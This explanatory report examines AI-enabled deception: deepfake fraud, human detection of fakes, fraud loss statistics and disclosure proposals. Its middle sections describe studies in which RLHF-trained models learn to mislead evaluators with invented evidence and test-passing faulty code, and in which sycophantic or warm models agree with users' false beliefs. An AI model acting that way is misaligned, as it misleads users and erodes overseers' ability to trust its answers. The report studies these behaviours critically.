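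Hong Kong police said they believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, and that the people on screen mostly gave orders. If so, the fraud did not need live face replacement. The video was probably more convincing because several familiar people seemed to agree, although the same criminals had faked them all. Calling the chief financial officer back on a known number would have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

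### How well people detect fake video

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, Diel and colleagues found that people detected deepfakes with an average accuracy of 55.5% across all media and 57.3% for video. Neither figure was reliably better than guessing. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of faces in still images and similarly finds that untrained people are often near chance on high-quality fakes.

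Some newer experiments report better results. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. They were equally confident about both, though they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. The difference between this result and the meta-analysis probably comes more from the choice of fakes than from the people who judged them.

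Feedback makes people slightly better at telling real clips from fake ones. The 110 participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) judged 63.3% of clips correctly in the first round and 68.0% in the second, after the researchers had corrected them. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points across the two rounds, so people are likely to trust their own judgment too much. Combining people's judgments with a detector's can also help, according to earlier work discussed in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), but a wrong result from the detector can lead people to abandon a correct answer.

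These results may overstate how well people detect fakes. The clips in *Fooling the Mind Twice* came from collections several years old, made before generators could produce synchronized sound. The participants also knew that they were looking for fakes. The Arup employee, by contrast, had been suspicious only until the video call.

### Crude fakes and old footage

Deceivers don't need a good deepfake if something simpler works. In 2019 someone slowed down a real video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, and the altered version reached millions of people. Putting a false caption on a real photograph takes even less work.

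Experimental evidence supports this objection, at least for political news. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. The researchers found little evidence that deepfake videos were uniquely good at fooling voters or changing their opinion of a politician. People were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever form the evidence took.

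The videos are now six years old, and some viewers may have noticed flaws that a current generator would not leave. But better video might not change the result much if people accept or reject a scandal mainly because of the party involved. Similarly, an old picture of another fire could probably have had the same effect as the fake 2023 photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon.

The objection is much weaker when a fake has to fit one person and one occasion. The Arup fraudsters had no old footage of the chief financial officer asking that employee for money, just as someone claiming expenses for a dinner that never happened has no genuine receipt to submit. A skilled forger could already make the receipt with editing software, so AI mostly saves time and skill. Without the fake video call, the Arup fraudsters would have had to rely on an email or a phone call, and the employee had already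 doubted their written message. Realistic images and video therefore probably add more risk in fraud against particular people and companies than in political news.

### When real evidence is dismissed as fake

Better fakes also help people who want to deny something real. In 2019 the law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney called this benefit the liar's dividend, as Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* recounts. The deceiver doesn't have to make a fake, as long as the audience knows fakes exist.

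Lawyers have tried to cast doubt on recordings in court by suggesting they were faked. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes how the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who faced charges over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, argued that the prosecution had used deepfakes. Tesla's lawyers argued that old recordings of Elon Musk discussing the safety of self-driving cars might be fake. A jury convicted Reffitt, and the judge in the Tesla case rejected the company's reasoning. Voters mostly lack the time that courts have to hear evidence about where a recording came from.

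In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false denials work for politicians. Across five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal and then read the politician's response. The false denials either stressed that misinformation is everywhere, so nobody can know what is true, or accused opponents of a smear.

When the evidence was a written report, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or said nothing. The benefit appeared across the political spectrum. When the evidence was a video, claiming that nobody could know what was true did not help, although there were some signs that blaming opponents did. This suggests that in the early 2020s people still trusted video more than text.

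Grohmann and colleagues thought it too early to conclude that video was safe from false denials. About half of the videos in the earlier experiments were already somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny. In early 2024, Grohmann's team showed 182 people in Germany one of two real clips of American state politicians slurring their speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

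The denial worked much better than the apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after calling the video a deepfake, and about 3.0 each after apologizing. Participants who read the denial were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

The two sets of experiments are broadly compatible, because Schiff and colleagues compared a denial of video evidence with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. Admitting to being drunk at work may be very damaging. Increased suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the advantage politicians gained from denial, so most of that advantage may have come from avoiding the admission.

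Participants were suspicious even without a denial. People who had read an apology from the politician rated the genuine clips 4.1 and 3.3 on average, on a scale where 1 meant not manipulated, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated. The study is small and most participants were students, so the exact scores may not generalize.

An investigator at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark worries that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). Footage can support an honest claim or expose a false one, so either an ordinary customer or the insurer may lose money when nobody believes it.

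## Warm and confident answers that mislead without a deceiver

A chatbot can lead a user to believe something false, or to trust an answer more than it deserves, even when nobody wants it to. This can happen because developers train models partly on what people approve of, and people often approve of an answer without knowing whether it is right.

### How approval becomes the target

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a large number of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training favors correct answers only to the extent that the judges could recognize them and the reward model could learn from those judgments.

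Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that people approve and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = ca + (1 − c)w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are correct, and that people approve 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 55% of all answers. Better answers could raise approval to 65%, but 83% of them would have to be correct. Approval would also reach 65% if the wrong answers became more convincing and people approved 60% of them. The approval rate for wrong answers is the measure of deception here, because it counts wrong answers that people believe.

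### Banal deception

The media scholar Simone Natale argues that deception is part of how media normally work, not just a result of communication going wrong, as researchers often assume (*Digital media and the banalization of deception*, 2025). An earlier article, *E se l'inganno è banale?* (2021), uses "banal deception" for everyday situations in which media draw on people's perception and psychology to achieve particular effects, even if nobody is malicious. Natale's book *Deceitful Media* (2021) applies the idea to AI and treats this kind of deception as the basis of all interaction between people and computers.

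Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that the social cues that help chatbot users, such as empathetic phrasing or the dots that suggest someone is typing, also deceive them. Users contribute to the deception by filling in the gaps with their own social expectations. They see this as a reason for hope, since people who contribute to their own deception may be able to stop. Narwane and colleagues suggest raising awareness and adding some friction to conversations.

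This position paper reports no experiment and uses a looser idea of deception than causing a false belief. A film shows still pictures fast enough to look like movement, which exploits viewers' perception without misinforming them. Similarly, someone can enjoy a chatbot's friendly tone while knowing that a program produced it. The tone deceives only if the user comes to believe something false, such as that the model cares about them or that a wrong answer is right.

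The main example that Narwane and colleagues give has the same problem. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT reinforced his emotional dependence and gave him information about methods. The allegations are grave, but most of the alleged harm doesn't depend on a false belief.

Banal deception is better evidence that people may misplace their trust than that they are being deceived. To show deception, an experiment has to measure whether people believe more wrong answers.

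### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this. They used RLHF to train small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People with relevant experience then had three minutes to judge each reading answer or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

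| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

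Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the models were trained. The trained models backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

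Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences and a newer chatbot, giving the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, the newer chatbot's accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from having the full story. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models on the other two setups, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

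The results show what can happen when the training signal contains almost no information about the truth, but they do not show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The risk is probably greatest for questions that judges can't check in the time they have. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users or flatter them.

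### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

People can trust a model's answer more just because its explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right from its explanations alone. The explanations varied in length and in how confident they sounded.

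People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short explanations more than bare answers. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, the chance of rating a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were more informative than their explanations. The probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. These correspond to d′ values of roughly 1.0 and 0.3.

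The models are now old, and the researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence would vary widely. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. People may have less misplaced confidence in a current model because it makes fewer mistakes, but a long explanation could still make a wrong answer more convincing.

### What people like about an agreeable answer

People also tend to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and had more trust in the model that gave them.

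Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini that differed only in their instructions. One had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

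The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and 198 others use one to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But the researchers detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails.

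These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The participants were discussing matters of opinion or improving their own writing, so they had little chance to notice that one version was more accurate. They may simply have disliked being challenged.

The sycophantic versions did not get better ratings than the ordinary model, so a developer could avoid extra flattery with no apparent loss of approval. Making the ordinary model less agreeable would improve its accuracy under pressure, but users might like it less.

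### Warm, original and cold models

In principle, a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer affects how readily it agrees. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

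For comparison, they also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

| Version | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 4% to 35%, depending on the task |
| Warm | 7.4 percentage points more than the original on average |
| Warm, when the user sounded sad | 11.9 points more |
| Warm, when the user stated a false belief | 11 points more |
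| Cold | Between 13 points fewer and 3 points more |

The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points for the warm models, presumably for particular models and conditions, since the average on plain questions was lower. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

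The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. This suggests that most had not become less capable overall.

The cold models show that neither the conversations nor the training process was enough to cause the extra errors, at least in the three models tested. They do not prove that warmth itself was responsible, because cold replies are also more direct, which may help a model get answers right and hide any damage from the training. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had cold versions of only two models. The later paper added GPT-4o and changed "makes" in the title to "can".

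A better comparison would be a model trained on the same kind of conversations without any change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, either unchanged, rewritten to be warm, or rewritten in a tone that suited the topic.

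All three versions became less accurate. On the general knowledge, misconception and medical questions that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with unchanged replies, 5.9 with warm ones and 5.8 with adapted ones (calculated from the published scores). Shi and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between long chat conversations and short test questions.

Both studies may be right. Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions only of their larger models, while Shi and colleagues tested only small ones. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any training of this kind, whereas larger ones may lose it mainly from training on warm replies. Training a larger model on unchanged replies would help settle the question, but neither study did this.

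Shi and colleagues also got different results for emotional users. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their test questions, models became more honest in a test that pressures them to contradict their own beliefs, but their medical reasoning usually got worse. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering their question, which was unhelpful but not misleading.

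### Changing the tone without losing the benefit

Researchers have tried several ways to keep a model useful while making it less misleading.

| Change | Intended effect | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training for a less human-like tone (Cheng and colleagues) | Replies sounded less human | Lower score on an ordinary chat test, but no clear loss of user preference |
| Matching the wording to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | People judged the answers' reliability better | None found, but user satisfaction not measured |
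| Adapting the tone to the topic (Shi and colleagues) | Less sycophancy in three small models | About 2 points of accuracy on factual questions, and 11 points on coding in one model |

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, needed a way to measure how human a text sounds. They used GPT-2, an old language model, to estimate how likely the text is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said". The score is

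log(P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said"))

A positive score means the text sounds more like a person. In several large collections of user ratings, people slightly preferred answers that sounded less human, although they liked a more human tone in greetings.

Cheng and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred one also sounded less human. The model improved on tests of reasoning, safety and difficult conversations, but scored lower on a test of ordinary chat, where the answer marked as better often begins with a phrase like "Sure, I can help with that!" On 500 prompts, people preferred the retrained model 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the original friendlier, while others found the retrained model less wordy or disliked a machine pretending to care.

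This is encouraging evidence that answers can be useful without a human-like tone. But the experiment measured only how human the answers sounded and how much people liked them, not whether people believed fewer wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether deception decreased.

Steyvers and colleagues measured something closer to deception. They showed different people the same answer with different wording, such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust followed the model's accuracy more closely.

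Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, though. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside an experiment, someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask an expert, and most of the benefit may come from that.

Shi and colleagues tried to limit warmth to situations that need it. They made a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that closely matched their tests. Replies about mathematics were direct, replies to users with mistaken views were firm, medical replies were professional, and only replies to people who needed emotional support were warm. A second version of the training set used warm replies throughout.

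With these better-matched examples, even the version that was warm throughout lost less than one point on the same factual questions, compared with about two for the adapted version. But in the test of honesty under pressure, the warm version's average score fell by 15 points, while the adapted version's rose by two. Some of that gap may come from the firm replies, which taught the adapted version to disagree, rather than from using less warmth. It is hard to tell because Shi and colleagues did not include a version with unchanged replies this time.

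The gains were also small on the measures that mattered most. The Llama model resisted agreeing with the user in 9.6% of its answers, up from 3.7%, so it still gave sycophantic answers more than 90% of the time. Its empathy score in counselling conversations rose only from 3.47 to 3.57. This training avoided most of the loss of accuracy, but it didn't produce a model that was both much warmer and reliably willing to disagree.

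### Measuring emotional reliance

Accuracy tests provide little evidence about whether people become too dependent on a warm voice. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance that compares GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex voice model, with the older Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88, where higher is better, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a separate set of artificial prompts, GPT-Live did as well as or better than its predecessor in every category.

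The scores come from difficult examples, drawn from the voice conversations of users who had agreed to share them. They do not measure how often problems occur in ordinary use, and a score of 0.82 does not mean 18% of users become dependent. OpenAI built the test around cases the older model did not handle well, which should favour the newer one, so the fall is slightly more worrying than it looks.

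The test may also have been too small to detect a real change. If the score is the share of prompts that a model handled correctly, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would need about 270 prompts per model to be statistically significant. The non-significant result means that the test could not rule out chance, but it does not show that the two models were equally safe.

A larger test of this kind would still only measure individual replies. To find out whether a more expressive voice makes people dependent, researchers would have to assign people to different voices and follow them for weeks or months. They would also need to ask what people believed about the model, because someone can rely on it heavily without believing anything false about it. Rules that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI would do little to help a user who already knows this but still thinks the chatbot cares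 about them.

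## How much fraud the record shows

In experiments, AI has persuaded volunteers to give away sensitive information, click on phishing links and install apps. These experiments don't measure whether criminals steal more money because of AI. The most detailed evidence on that comes from the complaints that victims file.

### The FBI's count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) were related to AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the $20,699 average for all complaints.

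The average is high mostly because 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which tends to cost victims a great deal with or without AI. The averages below are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type | Average AI-related loss | Average loss, all complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $632.0m | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
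| Business email compromise | $30.3m | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | $19.5m | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0m | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | $7.1m | 0.9% | $27,000 | $25,000 |

If every AI-related complaint had cost the average for its type, losses would have been about $667 million. They were actually $799 million, or 20% more. Both figures cover only the 13,496 complaints that the FBI breaks down by type, and the FBI doesn't explain why this is fewer than the headline number. Even the 20% difference may not be an effect of AI. Fraudsters may save their best tools for richer targets, and people who lose more money may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

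### Why the count could be too low or too high

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to AI. The label therefore depends on what victims noticed or believed, and experiments suggest this is a poor guide to whether AI was used.

The count of AI-related fraud could be too low because victims often can't tell that AI was used. Someone who receives a well-written email has no reason to mention AI. The FBI puts AI-related investment losses at $632 million and all investment losses at more than $8 billion. It says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraud did not use AI.

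The count could be too high because some victims assume that a machine fooled them when a person did. Victims would also naturally mention AI in a complaint if the scammers claimed to be selling it, even if people had written the whole pitch. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025) listed "AI washing", in which scammers claim that their fake trading bots use AI to earn impossible returns, among the main online investment scams. ASIC (2026) later released a suspected scam advert for a system called Deep Blue that supposedly predicted stock prices with 85% accuracy. Since investment fraud dominates the AI-related losses, complaints about such schemes could inflate the total considerably.

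Surveys can include fraud that victims never reported to authorities, but they still rely on victims to recognize AI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimates that individuals lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Victims reported 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Respondents said that about 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Gallup did not report losses for those scams separately, but they would total about $8 billion if the average loss was the same as for other scams.

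The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a similar figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. This is about seven times the FBI's AI-related total, and the federation's estimate for all online crime exceeds the FBI's by about the same factor. The AI fraud figure therefore seems to be the FBI's count scaled up for underreporting, with the same errors, rather than an independent measurement.

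### Losses in other countries

Fraud losses have not risen in every rich country as AI tools have improved. If AI had made fraud much more profitable everywhere, losses should have risen in most of these countries.

| Reported losses | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, all crimes reported to IC3 | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn |
| United Kingdom, payments that victims made themselves | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m |
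| Australia, all scams | A$3.1bn | A$2.7bn | A$2.0bn | A$2.2bn |

In Singapore, scam losses fell 17.9% to S$913 million in 2025, and the number of cases fell 27.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Police credited their anti-scam work and public education.

The British figures are the most informative because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates frauds into two types by how they work. In the first type, the victim means to pay a real person or company and a criminal diverts the money, for example by posing as the bank, a supplier or the boss. Losses from these frauds fell to £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of the total, down from over half in 2020. They include "CEO fraud", the category closest to the Arup case, which cost only £5.6 million. In the second type, the victim means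 to pay the fraudster, for an investment that doesn't exist or to help an online lover. Losses from these frauds rose 35% to a record £437 million.

Losses declined in scams that impersonate a bank or a boss, where cloned voices and faces should help most. The clones may still convince people, because bank checks can stop a payment even after the customer has been fooled. British banks check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, which can catch a diverted payment but does little when the customer wants to pay the fraudster. Investment and romance scams can also take years to come to light, so some of the 2025 rise reflects fraud from earlier years.

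Similarly, two measures of phone fraud fell while voice cloning improved greatly. The share of British fraud losses from cases that began by phone or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. In Australia, reports of scam calls were 73.7% below their 2021 level, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), after phone companies began blocking suspicious calls in large numbers.

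More recent Australian figures are mixed. According to Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026), losses reported to two national services in the first half of 2026 rose 1% on the previous period to A$554 million, while the number of reports fell 11%.

In August 2026 ASIC warned that scammers were using AI to build networks of fake websites, reviews, news articles and celebrity endorsements, so that people who search for an investment online find apparent confirmation. It took down more than 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, up 182%. But takedowns depend on the regulator's effort as well as the number of scams, and ASIC had expanded the programme in 2025 to include social media adverts. Australians reported losing A$7.4 million to scams that used the ten most impersonated entries on ASIC's list of public figures, compared with the A$838 million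 they lost to all investment scams in 2025.

### Saving labour or creating a convincing fake

Most of the AI uses that officials and companies describe save scammers labour. The FBI says that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to the victim. Ruth Ray of UK Finance said in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* that AI makes it quick and easy to set up websites for a business that is not what it seems. The fake networks that ASIC describes are a larger version of this. Scammers could always pay people to write fifty false reviews, so AI mainly makes such reviews cheaper.

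AI companies can see more of AI's role in fraud than victims can because they can inspect users' requests. In June 2025, OpenAI described a group, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write job offers for a scam in languages including Swahili and Haitian Creole. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude for writing emotionally intelligent messages in romance scams. It also described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs they lacked the skills for. Writing and translation are prominent in all these cases, and none depended on a lifelike voice or face.

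These reports show that fraudsters use the models, but not how much money fraudsters make with them. They cover only the users the companies caught, and leave out criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out.

Some fraud does need realism. Brendan Thomas, who heads Australia's financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, said in November 2026 that criminals were using AI to create synthetic identities and forge documents, including in a large mortgage fraud (Tchetchenian (2026), in *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have ‘chilling effect’ on consumers*). He gave no figure for the losses. Victims told the FBI they lost just over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. This was about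 0.02% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

### Three imitated voices

The calls that imitated President Biden before the 2024 New Hampshire primary show how quickly and cheaply a voice can be faked. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording for a political consultant, told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. It didn't have to be very good, because Biden's voice was familiar and easy to find online, and a recording doesn't have to answer questions. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million.

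The impostor who imitated Marco Rubio in 2025 sent text messages and voicemails through the messaging app Signal. Leaving voicemails avoided live conversation. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. An attempt that takes so little effort can be worth making on a foreign minister even if it will almost certainly fail. In May 2025 the FBI warned about messages impersonating senior US officials, and it warned again in December because they were continuing.

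The victim in the third case did lose money. In May 2026 a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. Arshad (2026) recounts in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that Del Mastro then heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologizing. She followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico while her daughter was at work.

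The voice spoke only briefly, and a person did the rest. Arshad reports no forensic evidence that the voice was a clone, and an accomplice sobbing over the phone might also have fooled a terrified parent. If it was a clone, it may have made the threat more believable, but it saved very little labour, and a criminal who has to spend five hours on each victim cannot rob many people in a day.

### How much AI adds

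Sceptics can point out that fraud was already growing quickly before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year, compared with about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, the later growth was slightly faster, at $3.5 billion a year compared with $3.1 billion, but there was no sudden jump. Even if every AI-related loss in 2025 was new that year, AI would account for only about a fifth of the increase over 2024.

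Much fraud also has little need for AI. In Britain, 71% of the cases in which victims made the payment themselves were purchase scams, where someone pays for an item, such as a phone or a concert ticket, that never arrives. The June 2026 monitor from Open Banking (2026) covers payments made through other companies' apps. The companies that contributed to it thought fraud was "evolving in sophistication rather than changing fundamentally", though the monitor describes this feedback as anecdotal.

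Fraud totals can't show what would have happened without AI, so they can't establish its marginal risk. AI could raise the number of attempts while better defences reduce the share that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new bank checks alone would have cut losses by 30%, but AI raised the remaining losses by 20%. Losses would then be 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of their old level. Official figures would show a 16% fall, and a reader might conclude that AI had no effect.

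Scam attempts in Britain may be growing faster than successful scams. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, the fraud-detection company BioCatch says that attempts at nine financial institutions rose 62% in 2025, while UK Finance counted only 7% more successful cases. If those institutions were typical, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. But BioCatch sells fraud defences, its definition of an attempt may not match UK Finance's definition of a case, and the figures don't show whether AI caused the extra attempts.

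On this evidence, cloned voices and faces probably account for a small share of reported losses so far. Cheaper writing, translation and websites could account for a much larger share, but the official totals are compatible with almost any figure.

### Data that would settle it

Investigators could examine the messages, recordings and seized devices from a random sample of fraud cases to establish whether the criminals used AI. They could then rely on evidence instead of victims' guesses, and distinguish a fake trading bot from a real language model. Banks and phone companies would also need to publish figures for both attempted fraud and losses, using the same definitions every year.

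Neither would show how much fraud AI had added, since a criminal who used it might have succeeded without it. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison. Models became fluent in some languages years after others, so researchers could check whether fraud rose faster in countries whose languages models had just learned to write well. If losses rose 40% there and 25% in similar countries where the models' fluency had not changed, the 15-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of AI's effect, provided that bank rules had not changed at the same time.

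When AI companies ban a fraud group's accounts, they could pass the details to banks, which could check whether payments to the group fall and how soon they recover. A brief dip would suggest that the group had easily found another model or gone back to human writers. Records seized from scam compounds could also show whether each worker brought in more money after the compound adopted AI.

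## Telling people they are dealing with AI

Disclosure is meant to remove only a false belief, and it leaves the AI system as capable and pleasant as before. A company can have its phone agent introduce itself as an AI, put a label beside a chat or video, or give the agent a voice that always sounds like a machine. People who value the system for what it does, and not for seeming human, should lose very little.

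These forms differ in how reliably they reach people. A spoken introduction takes a few seconds and works on any phone, but someone who joins the call late won't hear it. A label can stay on the screen throughout a chat, but a label on a video may disappear when someone copies and shares the video. A robotic voice lasts as long as the speech does and needs no translation, but it makes the product sound less natural.

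What a disclosure can correct depends mostly on its content.

| Disclosure | False belief it can correct | What people may still get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am an AI", or a robotic voice | That a human is present | Who runs the system, and whether its claims are true |
| "This video is a deepfake" | That the person shown said those words | Whether the words are true |
| "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong" | That its answers are impartial | Whether they themselves are in the right |
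| Who a chatbot works for and what it is trying to achieve | That it is neutral, or works for someone else | Whether its claims are true |

### A voice that always sounds like a machine

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan proposed that all talking AIs and robots should pass their speech through a ring modulator. This is an old audio effect that multiplies a voice by a steady low tone. If x(t) is the voice, f is the frequency of the tone and m is the strength of the effect, one way to apply it is

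y(t) = x(t) × (1 + m cos 2πft)

Multiplying two tones creates new ones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz contains tones at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, which the ear hears as a single note because they are all multiples of 200. A 30 Hz modulator adds tones at 170 and 230 Hz, 370 and 430 Hz, and so on. These aren't multiples of 200, so the voice sounds rough and metallic. At 20% strength, each added tone is only a tenth as strong as the original beside it, which leaves the words mostly intact.

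Schneier and Raghavan suggested a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. They wanted a cue that would work in any language and in clips as short as a second, without limiting what the AI could say. A ring modulator also takes little computing power to run during a live call, and many people already associate the sound with robots. The makers of *Doctor Who* used a ring modulator at about 30 Hz for the Daleks' voices in the 1960s.

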